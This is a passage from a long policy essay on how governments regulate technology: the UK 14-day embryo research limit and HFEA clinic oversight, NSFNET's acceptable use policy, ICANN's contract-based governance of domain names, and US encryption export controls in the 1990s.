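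Moving the limit could also weaken trust. If Parliament does so soon after scientists are able to reach it, opponents will reasonably ask whether it was ever meant to restrain anyone, and whether 28 days will last any longer. Supporters can reply that Parliament would be changing the law openly, after a long debate, rather than letting the rule erode. That reply is fair as long as the public has a real chance to reject the change.

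The evidence on public opinion mildly favours a change. In an earlier public dialogue, most participants supported extending or changing the rule if the new one was strictly regulated, according to BBC Science Focus. But they had spent 15 hours on the subject, including meetings with scientists, so their views may differ from those of people who have never thought about it.

The Nuffield Council has been running a larger exercise as part of its own review of the limit. It organised 41 "community conversations" with 135 people, starting in November 2025, and a citizens' summit of more than 100 people in 2026. It says it wants to set out the options for the government, not to campaign for one of them. In November 2025 the council's *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) promised a final report by mid-2026, but by June the date had moved to the autumn. In early December its *Public dialogue*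 (2026) web page still invited visitors to explore three possible approaches through fictional conversations, and the final report did not appear to be out.

Other countries have not rushed to change the limit either. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research. Previously they could use only embryos left over from treatment. The new law still requires them to stop at 14 days, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026).

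### Why the HFEA wants to fine clinics

Most of the HFEA's work concerns ordinary fertility treatment, where its difficulties come more from business than from new science. In the 1990s a typical clinic belonged to the National Health Service (NHS) or to the doctors who ran it. Most clinics are now private, many belong to large groups with outside investors, and patients pay for 73% of treatment themselves.

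When a clinic breaks the rules, the HFEA can suspend its licence or add conditions to it only if the HFEA has, or suspects it has, grounds to revoke the licence. This makes the milder sanctions almost as hard to justify as revocation. The HFEA says that, as a result, a clinic may operate below the required standard for longer than it should.

When the HFEA does suspend a licence, it acts quickly. In March 2024 it suspended the licence of the Homerton Fertility Centre in London with immediate effect, after errors in freezing had destroyed or damaged some patients' embryos. Few people would object to that, but a suspension also disrupts the treatment of patients whose embryos are unharmed, and some of them may be running out of time to have a child. It is therefore a poor response to bad record-keeping or misleading advice.

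The HFEA therefore wants the power to fine clinics. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates most other health care in England, already has this power. Some respondents to the HFEA's consultation feared that wealthy clinics would treat fines as a cost of doing business, or pass them on to patients. The small fines proposed for SpaceX show that the first worry is realistic. Fines would have to be large enough to matter to a clinic's owners, and the HFEA would still need the power to close a dangerous clinic.

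Appeals cause further delay. A clinic that contests an HFEA decision can usually delay it for many months, unless the HFEA suspends its licence. The same procedure applies when the HFEA wants to change the standard conditions for every clinic, and it says the risk of an expensive challenge from even one clinic can deter it from doing so. Licence conditions can therefore be hard to change, though they are still easier to change than an Act of Parliament.

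The Act also relies heavily on the person responsible, who cannot share the job or appoint a deputy. In a commercial group, one individual may hold the position at several clinics while people elsewhere control the money. Private clinics do not have to show the HFEA that they are financially sound, and the HFEA does not vet their shareholders. Parliament designed the role for a doctor running a clinic, and it works badly for a chain of clinics.

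### Paid extras and online clinics

Many clinics sell "add-ons", extra treatments or tests that are supposed to improve the chance of having a baby. Most have little good evidence behind them. The HFEA publishes ratings of add-ons, and a red rating means that an add-on may be unsafe or may make treatment less effective. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2023) found that some clinics still routinely offered red-rated add-ons. The HFEA cannot stop a clinic from offering them as long as the clinic has explained the risks to the patient.

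In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, Baroness Gerada described a composite patient who had spent nearly £30,000 and still had no baby, according to Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation*. Better information helps, but a desperate patient may still pay for a treatment with a small chance of success, whatever its rating, especially if her own doctor offers it. The Act does not explicitly mention protecting patients, although it protects the embryo in detail.

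Some online fertility businesses don't need a licence, because the HFEA licenses premises. A company can arrange consultations, tests and appointments over the internet without one if it leaves egg collection and embryo transfer to a licensed clinic. Some of these companies list an "HFEA regulatory fee" in their prices, which makes them look regulated. Apricity, one of the best known, closed suddenly in December 2024. Its patients worried about their embryos and their money, and officials could only suggest complaining to trading standards, the local consumer-protection service.

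The HFEA has sometimes got results without new powers. Twins and triplets are the greatest health risk of IVF, and clinics used to cause many of them by transferring several embryos at once. The HFEA revised its code of practice and worked with medical bodies to persuade doctors and patients that extra embryos added little to the chance of a birth, and multiple births fell sharply. However, the HFEA says it still has no direct way to deal with the few clinics whose rates remain high. Persuasion worked well here because the safer practice cost most clinics little, whereas a clinic that stops selling add-ons loses income.

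Treatment in licensed clinics is generally safe. The HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers, reports that fewer than 1% of more than 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage or donation in 2024–25 involved an incident. This figure is reassuring about laboratory mistakes but does not show whether patients are paying for things that do not work.

Not everyone wants a stronger HFEA. Robert Winston, whose team achieved the first pregnancy after embryo testing, told the Lords that the authority was no longer fit for purpose and that IVF should be regulated like other medicine. He said inspectors had praised his laboratory one year and condemned it the next, although nothing had changed except the inspectors. One scientist's account of his own inspections is weak evidence about the whole system. The independent review considered merging the HFEA with another regulator and concluded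 that this would save little and might damage public confidence.

### Waiting for Parliament

The HFEA wants Parliament to put more of the rules into regulations, as with mitochondrial donation. Ministers could then propose a new limit on embryo research, for example, and each House would vote on it without reopening arguments about surrogacy or donor anonymity. The HFEA also wants more discretion to approve new treatments on a trial basis. It would report regularly to a parliamentary committee so that it does not seem to be "writing its own rules".

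This would make the law easier to update but also make the strictest limits easier to relax. Many MPs accepted embryo research in 1990 on the understanding that only Parliament could change certain limits. The power over mitochondrial donation kept much of that protection because it covered one narrow purpose. A general power to accommodate new science would provide less protection, and Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them. A power to change only the length of the research period, up to a maximum set in the Act, would be easier to defend.

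Even modest reforms have moved slowly. The HFEA began speaking publicly about changing the law in 2020 and published its proposals in November 2023, after ministers had asked for them. In the debate on 4 June 2026, Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, called for a select committee and a draft bill. According to Hansard (2026), Baroness Blake replied for the government that its legislative programme was very full and that it could not reform the Act in the current parliamentary session. She said that ministers would consider a committee. Westminster Brief's *IVF Treatment* records that on 1 July another minister told the Lords that the reforms under consideration included powers over add-ons, but she did not announce a bill.

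Lack of parliamentary time explains only part of the delay. The HFEA must inspect every clinic at least once every two years, however good its record, which leaves less time for the worst ones. The independent review pointed out in 2023 that ministers could change the inspection rules, and some of the rules on how clinics are managed, by an order under a 2006 law on reducing regulatory burdens. In its briefing for the June 2026 debate, the HFEA still complained that it could not match its inspections to the risks.

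## The internet: conditions on a public network and contracts for domain names

The internet is a collection of separately owned networks that exchange data using shared technical rules, or protocols. Some countries license the companies that sell connections to it, but no single authority decides who may join, and no government has licensed the internet as a whole the way Britain licenses embryo research. The US government controlled parts of it by helping to pay for the long-distance network that linked American universities, and through contracts for the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use.

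### A network for researchers

In 1969 the Defense Department's research agency started ARPANET, a network for government-funded researchers. Only about half of the large American research universities had a connection, by one estimate in *NSFNET* (Frazer, 1995), the final report on the network that replaced ARPANET. Within those universities, often only the computer science department had access.

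The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, opened its own network, NSFNET, in 1986. It first linked five supercomputer centres and an atmospheric research centre, and by mid-1987 researchers had overloaded it. NSF then chose Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, to build a faster version with IBM and the telephone company MCI. NSF signed a cooperative agreement with Merit because an ordinary grant would have given the agency little say in how Merit managed the network.

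The new network opened in July 1988 and had three levels. Campus networks connected to regional networks, which connected to each other through a national "backbone". NSF paid part of the regional networks' costs and let them use the backbone free of charge.

NSF set the terms of use for the whole backbone, although its partners bore most of the cost. NSF spent $57.9 million on the backbone over seven and a half years. *Commercialization of the Internet* (Kahin, 1990), a report on a Harvard workshop, put NSF's share at under $3 million of roughly $10 million a year. The state of Michigan paid $1 million, and IBM and MCI supplied the rest in services.

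One of those terms was that networks use TCP/IP, a set of protocols that any manufacturer could adopt. Stephen Wolff, who ran NSF's networking division, credited this requirement with creating an industry. He told a congressional hearing in March 1992 that the machines that direct network traffic had cost $120,000 before NSFNET, and that much faster ones now cost under $10,000 (*Management of NSF Network*, Habermann, Hood and colleagues, 1992). Wolff was defending his own programme, and computer equipment was getting cheaper anyway. But TCP/IP remained the internet's standard long after NSF stopped paying for the backbone, because a network that abandoned it would have cut itself off from all the others.

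### What people could use the backbone for

NSF's acceptable use policy did not last nearly as long. *Access to and acceptable use of NREN networks* (Partan, 1992), a mailing-list post, reproduces the February 1992 version. That version allowed "open research and education" at American institutions, and companies' research arms could take part when they shared their work openly. A scientist could use the backbone to apply for a research grant, debate a point in her field, or write to a foreign colleague whose network gave Americans access in return. A company could announce a new product for use in research, but it could not advertise.

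NSF's policy barred extensive private use and most for-profit activity, such as paid consulting and selling tickets to sports events. NSF set these limits partly because its founding statute directed it to support computing mainly for research and education. Its lawyers considered the policy the most generous possible reading of that statute. NSF also wanted to avoid competing with commercial networks, according to Perlman (1995) in *Pricing the Internet*.

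The policy applied only to the backbone, and NSF expected other networks to write their own rules. It still affected private companies, because they needed the backbone to reach most universities. Suppose a software firm bought its connection from Performance Systems International (PSI), one of the first commercial internet providers. The firm could use the backbone to discuss a joint research project with a professor in Michigan, but not to send her an advertisement. PSI could not use the backbone to carry the firm's invoices to another paying customer, so it had to find a private route for them.

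NSF could hardly enforce this, because the machines that carry messages cannot distinguish research from commercial ones. Perlman found that NSF had no realistic way to do so either and acted only after the fact, if at all. Grudin (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, recalls noticing commercial traffic on a visit to a Californian research institute in 1993. His hosts told him emphatically that lax enforcement was the reason.

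Mitchell Kapor, who chaired an association of commercial networks, told the 1992 hearing that publishers and database companies stayed off the network because they could not be sure what the policy allowed. Two years earlier, Kahin had found remarkably few commercial information services on the network and gave uneasiness about the rules as one of several reasons. The policy may therefore have been better at deterring services useful to researchers than at preventing violations.

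Regional networks disliked it too. They wanted business customers to help pay for the universities' connections, but they would have had to keep commercial and educational traffic apart. The president of their association compared this to having two telephones on every desk, one for each kind of call.

### The dispute over ANS

In September 1990, Merit, IBM and MCI announced a non-profit company, Advanced Network and Services (ANS), to take over running the backbone and make it thirty times faster. The faster backbone was part of ANS's own network, and NSF became in effect one of ANS's customers. ANS could therefore sell capacity on the same lines to businesses, and in 1991 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to do so. Those businesses had to pay at least the average cost of their connections, so that NSF's money would not subsidise them.

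ANS's competitors complained that NSF had given one company an exception to a rule that bound everyone else. PSI's president made the fullest case in written evidence to the hearing, *My testimony, House Subcommittee on Science* (Schrader, 1992). He said NSF had agreed to the arrangement without public notice or competing bids, and that the terms had stayed private until December 1991. He also pointed out that Douglas Van Houweling chaired the boards of both Merit and ANS when they negotiated with each other.

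Van Houweling told the same hearing that the government had not given ANS any of its assets and that ANS reinvested its commercial profits in the network. NSF's inspector general later concluded that Wolff had acted properly in approving the arrangement, but was less confident than usual in that conclusion because NSF had skipped several internal reviews.

Dialog's experience shows how much power ANS had. Dialog, which sold access to databases, bought a commercial connection from ANS to reach the whole internet. But ANS blocked commercial traffic to any regional network that had not signed its agreement, and most had not. Perlman says Dialog could reach only a quarter of the network, while Schrader, an ANS competitor, says fewer than 5% of users. According to Schrader, Dialog gave up and agreed to send only research and education traffic.

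Schrader was not impartial, but his main complaint was reasonable. A ban on commercial traffic is worth a great deal to the one company that is exempt from it. If NSF had lifted the ban for every provider at the same time, ANS would have had much less to sell.

PSI and other providers had already begun to bypass the backbone in 1991 by forming the Commercial Internet Exchange. Its members exchanged traffic through a shared connection point in California, with no limits on content. By the time of the hearing, the exchange linked more than 3,000 companies. ANS agreed to connect on a trial basis in June 1992. The exchange still carried only a small part of traffic, but companies that wanted to do business with one another no longer needed NSF's permission or had to accept ANS's terms.

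### Why the limit ended

Later in 1992 Congress amended NSF's founding statute to let it support networks that people also used substantially for purposes other than research and education, as long as the extra uses made the networks better at supporting that work. NSF did not rewrite its acceptable use policy (AUP) in response. Wolff explained why in a December 1993 mailing-list post, *What has NSF done to follow congressional AUP mandate?*, writing that NSF had "all but done away with" the policy (Wolff, 1993). NSF planned for private carriers to take over the backbone's ordinary traffic and connect at new exchange points that would have no use policy.

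Accounts of the timing differ. An NSF web page quoted in the same exchange as Grudin's recollection dates the change to March 1991, but the 1992 text still barred most for-profit activity. Businesses had acted before any formal announcement.

NSF paid for the new exchange points and gave the regional networks four years of shrinking grants to buy connections from commercial providers. It closed the backbone on 30 April 1995. NSFNET had linked about 200 networks in the summer of 1988 and 50,766, in 93 countries, by its last day.

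The policy lapsed because it was a condition of using NSF's network. Once private companies carried the traffic, NSF could no longer enforce the policy by denying access to people who broke it. NSF did restrict use of a new high-speed research network that it funded, but businesses could easily do without that one. To keep limits on commercial use of the internet in general, Congress would have had to pass a law that applied to private networks, and few people wanted one. A 1989 federal plan had said that industry should eventually take over running these networks from the government, so the end of the limit was largely a success on the government's own terms.

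### Choosing not to regulate

Congress did try to regulate online speech, through the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The Act made it a crime, with up to two years in prison, to send "indecent" material to children over the internet or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down both rules in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*. The justices found the wording too vague. They also found that most people who posted online had no affordable way to check a reader's age, so the rules would have suppressed much speech that adults were entitled to see. The existing ban on obscenity stayed in force.

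In *Reno*, the Court rejected the government's argument that the internet should have no more protection than broadcasting, which the FCC licenses. Radio frequencies are scarce, so somebody has to decide who may use them, but one person's web page does not prevent anyone else from publishing. After the ruling, a general licensing requirement for online publishing would almost certainly have been unconstitutional in the United States.

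Another part of the same 1996 Act survived. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else wrote. Congress was responding to a New York case in which Prodigy, an early online service, was held potentially liable for a user's defamatory post. The court reasoned that Prodigy acted as a publisher because it removed some offensive messages, so a service could apparently protect itself by removing nothing. Section 230 ended that incentive and also protected services that removed material in good faith. It did not cover federal crimes or copyright infringement, but it removed most of the threat of lawsuits, which might otherwise have made websites more careful.

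Five days after the *Reno* decision, the White House published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which called for private companies to lead. The internet should develop as a "market driven arena not a regulated industry", in the words of the White House summary. President Clinton told federal agencies to follow the same principles in a directive (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). The directive was advice to officials and gave companies no legal rights. The administration did not apply the principles everywhere, since exporters of strong encryption software still needed a licence.

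### The list at the top of the internet

The domain name system was harder to leave to the market because it depends on a single list. When someone types example.org into a browser, a computer called a resolver, usually run by the person's internet provider, looks up the website's address. If it has no recent answer stored, it queries a root server for the location of the .org directory. That directory gives the location of the records for example.org, which contain the website's address.

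The root servers all hold copies of a short file called the root zone, which lists every ending, such as .com, .org or .uk, and the computers that hold each ending's directory. Anyone can write a different list, and some people have. But if two lists were in wide use, the same name might lead to different websites depending on which list a provider had chosen. Almost everyone therefore uses the same root zone, so whoever edits it can decide which endings work.

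In the 1990s two organisations shared this job. Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, ran the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which decided what should go on the list. He worked under government research contracts. Network Solutions, a private company under an agreement with NSF, edited the file and was the only seller of names ending in .com. Many engineers resented its monopoly.

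On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed the operators of eight root servers and asked them to copy the file from his computer instead of the one at Network Solutions, and all eight did. Only four others, most of them at government sites, still followed Network Solutions. Ordinary users did not notice, because the two files had the same contents. Ira Magaziner, Clinton's adviser on internet policy, demanded that Postel reverse the change. Postel called it a test and reversed it within about a week.

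Whatever Postel intended, the episode showed that official control of the root was weaker than it looked. Most of the operators had no contract obliging them to follow the government's chosen company, and they trusted Postel. But he gave way quickly when an official objected, and his university depended heavily on federal research money.

### ICANN and the government's contract

The Commerce Department's June 1998 policy statement, known as the White Paper, proposed handing the domain name system to a new private, non-profit body that would represent internet users around the world. Postel and others incorporated the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) in California that September. He died in October, before ICANN had properly begun work.

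The Commerce Department kept control at first. It signed an agreement with ICANN in November 1998, and from 2000 it contracted ICANN to perform the IANA functions, including changes to the root zone. The government did not pay ICANN for this work. If the managers of .fr wanted to move their directory to a new computer, ICANN checked the request and sent it to the department. An official confirmed that ICANN had followed the right procedure, and VeriSign, which had bought Network Solutions, edited the root zone file.

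The government could threaten to give the contract to someone else. In March 2012 it cancelled the bidding for a new contract, saying that no bid met its requirements, which included stricter rules on conflicts of interest. ICANN, the obvious candidate, had to apply again before it won the contract that July. The Commerce Department got this power over ICANN from a contract with an expiry date, not from a licensing statute.

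### How an obligation reaches the customer

ICANN binds thousands of companies through a chain of contracts. A registry, such as Verisign for .com, runs the directory for one domain ending and needs an agreement with ICANN. A registrar, such as GoDaddy, sells names to the public. Registries may sell only through ICANN-accredited registrars, and the accreditation agreement requires registrars to include certain terms in their customer contracts.

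One of those terms is the trademark dispute policy that ICANN adopted in 1999. Its first case concerned Michael Bosman, who registered worldwrestlingfederation.com that October. Three days later he offered to sell the name to the wrestling company for $1,000. The company complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization, one of the bodies ICANN had approved to hear such disputes.

To win, the company had to prove that the name was identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that Bosman had no legitimate interest in it, and that he had registered and used it in bad faith. In January 2000 the panellist found for the company and ordered the name transferred. Bosman had never signed anything with ICANN or the wrestling company, but he had accepted the policy when he bought the name from his registrar.

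A panel can only cancel or transfer a name, not award damages. If a customer who loses goes to court within ten working days, the registrar waits for the outcome. The process is much cheaper than most lawsuits and works across borders. Critics object that the complainant chooses which organisation hears the case, so those organisations have a reason to please trademark owners.

If a registrar ignores a panel's decision, ICANN can send it a formal notice of breach. The registrar then usually has 21 days to fix the breach. If it fails, ICANN can suspend it from selling new names or end its accreditation. Registrars need accreditation to sell .com names, so panel decisions bind them even though no official can fine them or prosecute their managers.

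Customers might also lose their websites when a registrar loses its accreditation, so ICANN arranges for another registrar to take over the names. This went badly at first. ICANN ended the accreditation of RegisterFly, an American registrar, in 2007, after customers had complained for months about losing names they had paid for. GoDaddy eventually took over hundreds of thousands of RegisterFly's names, but RegisterFly's records were incomplete. Registrars now have to deposit copies of their customer records with an independent company.

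The chain does not cover every domain ending. The organisations that run national endings, such as .uk and .de, mostly set their own rules, and many have no contract like Verisign's with ICANN.

### The end of American stewardship

Other governments had long objected that one country approved changes to a list they all relied on. Their complaints became harder to dismiss in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance of the internet. In March 2014 the Commerce Department said it would let the IANA contract end if internet users and companies could agree on a replacement. It ruled out handing its role to another government or a body that governments controlled.

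The negotiations took more than two years. Senator Ted Cruz led the opposition, arguing that the plan would give authoritarian governments more influence over the internet. Four states sued to stop it, but a federal judge in Texas refused to intervene, and the contract expired at the end of 30 September 2016. An affiliate of ICANN now does the IANA work. Groups representing companies, governments, technical experts and users can together reject ICANN's budget or remove its board.

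The change made no visible difference to users, and registrars' obligations continued. NSF's use policy had ended when NSF stopped providing the backbone, but the domain-name rules were already in contracts between ICANN and the companies. The companies still needed what ICANN controlled, so they had to keep following those rules after the government withdrew.

The government did not withdraw completely. It still limits the price of .com names through an agreement with Verisign, and ICANN is still a Californian charity subject to state law. In 2020 the owner of the .org registry wanted to sell it to a private investment firm for over $1 billion. Charities that used .org names objected, and California's attorney general urged ICANN to refuse. ICANN withheld its consent, and the sale collapsed.

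### Phishing and the 2024 amendments

Before 2024, a registrar had to investigate reports that criminals were using its domain names, but its contract did not clearly require it to stop them. ICANN negotiated new terms with registries and registrars, which voted for them, and the terms took effect on 5 April 2024. When a registrar has good evidence that someone is using a domain name for abuse, it must now act promptly to stop or disrupt the abuse, for example by suspending the name.

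The amendments define abuse narrowly, as phishing, malicious software, networks of hijacked computers and attempts to divert people to fake websites. Spam counts only when criminals use it to deliver one of these. Using a domain name to sell counterfeit handbags or spread false medical advice may be illegal, but the registrar's new duty does not cover it.

ICANN soon used the new terms. In July 2024 it sent a notice of breach to the Chinese company that runs .top, partly for failing to respond properly to reports of phishing. But a criminal whose domain name is suspended can buy another for a few dollars, often from a different registrar, so suspending individual names probably does less good than pressing the companies that attract the most abuse.

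### A model of shared governance?

Admirers see ICANN as proof that companies, engineers, governments and ordinary users can govern a global technology together, and they have a fair case. The domain name system has kept working through enormous growth, and ICANN's rules apply to companies in countries that would never have accepted an American regulator. ICANN did not need a treaty, which might have taken decades to negotiate. It can also add duties by amending its contracts, as it did in 2024, without waiting for dozens of parliaments to pass laws.

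Shared governance is less equal in practice than in principle. Anyone may attend ICANN's meetings, but registries and registrars can pay staff to follow years of technical discussion, and few users can. Most of ICANN's income also comes from fees on the names that those companies sell. ICANN can still decide against them, as the .org decision showed, but depending on their fees is a poor arrangement for a body that has to discipline them.

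The more serious objection is that ICANN governs very little. Its bylaws forbid it to regulate the services people run on the internet or the content they publish there. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove .ru from the internet. ICANN refused, saying it had to remain neutral and that its job was to keep the internet working. If it had agreed, governments would have asked it to settle other conflicts, and some countries might have set up a separate root.

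ICANN's members can co-operate partly because they all lose if the list breaks. They have no such shared interest in what websites should publish, how companies should use personal data or which products are too dangerous to sell. A body with the same structure would find it much harder to settle those questions, and companies would have more reason to leave.

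## Encryption: export licences for software, 1991 to 2000

Encryption software was the main exception to the Clinton administration's policy of leaving the internet to the market. Americans could write, sell and use any encryption within the United States, but they needed a federal licence to export strong encryption software. The US government used export law to control software itself, as it did again in June 2026 with a directive on AI models.

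Until the 1970s encryption was almost entirely a military technology. Then IBM designed a cipher that became the federal Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped that an expert committee would recommend legal limits on publishing such research. The committee suggested only that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how officials turned instead to export controls, which needed no new law. Diffie and Landau were not neutral, since Diffie had helped invent public-key cryptography and both worked for a computer company.

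### Keys and guessing

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In software the key is a number, and its length is measured in binary digits, or bits. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, from two for a one-bit key to four for two bits and eight for three. If the cipher has no other weakness, an eavesdropper can read the message only by trying keys until one works, and may have to try them all.

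In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The computer tested about 830,000 keys a second. A machine built two years later tested 88 billion a second. The table shows how long it would take to try every key at each speed, assuming all keys take the same effort to test.

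| Key length | Possible keys | At 830,000 a second | At 88 billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 41 bits | 2.2 trillion | 31 days | 25 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 700,000 years | 6.6 years |

On average, the search finds the key after trying about half the possibilities. Neither machine could feasibly find a 128-bit key, since even the faster one would need more than a hundred billion billion years. Using 128-bit encryption adds almost no burden for the user, so customers saw little reason to accept shorter keys.

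### A munition with a 40-bit exemption

US law listed encryption as a munition. To export it, a company had to apply to the State Department and name the product and the customer, but a company that sold through shops might not know who its customers were. The State Department consulted the NSA, and approval took weeks or months, often longer than businesses allowed for buying even a major computer system. Officials could refuse on broad national-interest grounds, without considering whether the buyer could get something similar elsewhere, and no court could review the decision.

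Some products escaped these rules. Banks could get encryption of any strength for money transactions, and programs that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering fell under the Commerce Department's lighter controls. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to extend those lighter controls to mass-market programs that used 40-bit keys and either of two approved ciphers. To test a program, the State Department sent the company that made it test data and a key, and the program passed if it encrypted the data correctly.

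Like the 14-day rule for embryos, the 40-bit limit on key length was easy to check. But the National Research Council's committee could find no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise.

The compromise suited neither side very well. Diffie and Landau estimated that a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month in 1992, so such a key could not protect a company's product plans or staff records for long enough. But even weak encryption would have hindered the NSA if enough people had used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select messages for recording, which is too short to break the encryption on each one.

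### Export editions

Companies responded by making weaker editions for foreign customers. Netscape sold its web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad. In 1996, Lotus used 64-bit keys in the international edition of its Notes software but gave the NSA 24 bits of each key, so the agency had only 40 left to guess.

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke the encryption that Netscape's export mode had applied to a test order with a made-up name and address. It took him eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. He pointed out that many people had access to that much computing power, so the export mode could not keep out even amateurs.

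Making a strong edition for the home market and a weak one for export was expensive, especially as the two had to work together. Foreign customers could also see that they were getting the weaker one. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so many companies preferred to sell one weak edition everywhere. Export licensing therefore limited encryption inside the United States, where Congress had never restricted it. Diffie and Landau argue that officials came to use the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for their effect abroad.

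Fear of the export rules led some software distributors and companies to remove more cryptography than the rules required. Kerberos, for example, was a program for checking the identity of computer users, a purpose the rules largely exempted. But it could also encrypt messages, so most of the sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code, including the part that the identity checks needed. One company told the National Research Council's committee that it had removed every kind of cryptography from a product because it expected trouble with exports.

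### PGP and the Zimmermann investigation

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon spread over the internet to other countries, and federal prosecutors began to investigate whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence.

During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the text programmers write to create a program, as a book. Its typeface was easy for scanners to read, so a buyer in another country could scan the pages and rebuild the working program. The government did not try to stop it.

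Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book influenced the decision. This is a guess, but a jury might well have wondered why Zimmermann should go to prison for software that anyone could legally post abroad in an envelope. He had faced the threat of prosecution for years, and it had done nothing to retrieve the copies.

### The Clipper chip

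In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a different approach, giving people strong encryption that the government could decrypt. The Clipper chip, designed for telephones, used 80-bit keys, with about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES. The government would split a key for each chip into two parts and give one to each of two federal agencies. Investigators with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both parts and listen.

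The government adopted the scheme as a voluntary standard in 1994, but hardly anyone else wanted it. Foreign companies had no reason to buy a telephone whose calls American officials could decrypt, and criminals could choose a different one. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's strong encryption while disabling the government's access.

### From the State Department to the Commerce Department

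In 1996 the National Research Council published its study of encryption policy, which Congress had requested. Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had received security clearances, and many critics of the government expected the committee to support government policy. The committee concluded instead that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks. Tech Monitor reported that it recommended making products with 56-bit DES easy to export and raising the limit periodically as technology improved.

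That November President Clinton moved the licensing of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Commerce's ordinary rules were lighter and, for instance, required officials to consider whether foreign companies already sold an equivalent product. But Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, exempted encryption from that requirement. He declared that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that officials could not discuss the evidence in public or in court without revealing secrets. He also gave the Justice Department a say in licensing decisions.

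The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration set out the details in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control* (1996). It offered a seven-day review for mass-market software with 40-bit keys. A company could export 56-bit products until the end of 1998 if it promised to develop or sell "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority read a message without the user's knowledge. The company also had to submit a business plan with milestones, and the bureau would check its progress every six months.

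The government was now using the licence to influence what companies designed, which revived much of the Clipper scheme. This arrangement lasted less than two years. In September 1998 the administration let companies export 56-bit products without key recovery. It also relaxed the rules on stronger encryption for some buyers, such as insurance companies and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

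### Bernstein and source code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials replied that he did, and that he also needed one for an academic paper describing the method. They withdrew the claim about the paper after he sued.

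Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly as a protest against the export rules, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn a text into a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back. Bernstein showed that a programmer could build an encryption system around almost any of them, which he thought made the legal distinction absurd.

By the time the case reached an appeals court, the Commerce Department was in charge of encryption exports. Its rules treated putting encryption software on the internet as an export unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. They also covered "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. They required a licence to export source code on a floppy disk, but not to export the same code in a printed book.

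In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges ruled for Bernstein. They held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs, so the constitutional protection of free speech applied. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it, but the majority rejected the view that speech loses its protection because it is also useful.

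The judges then examined how officials granted licences. The only test was whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests, which gave officials almost complete discretion. They had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The majority held that a licence to publish needs firmer limits. It stressed that its ruling was narrow and took no position on object code, the translated version that a computer runs.

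Judge Nelson dissented. He agreed that academics sometimes use source code to exchange ideas, but said that most people who obtain an encryption program want to hide their messages and could not understand its code. He therefore thought exporting source code was more like supplying a tool than making a speech. His argument fairly describes most users, but it is less persuasive about Snuffle, which could not encrypt anything until somebody added a missing part.

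The ruling never became binding precedent, because the court withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could hear the case. The government then changed its rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without deciding it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The same month, another appeals court also held, in a case from Ohio, that the constitution protects source code. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the old licence requirement was lawful.

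### Breaking a 56-bit key in 56 hours

American officials had long maintained that DES was hard to break. On 8 June 1998 Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department official, denied that the FBI could break it, according to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine. Less than six weeks later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, announced that it had spent under a year and less than $250,000 building a machine to break DES.

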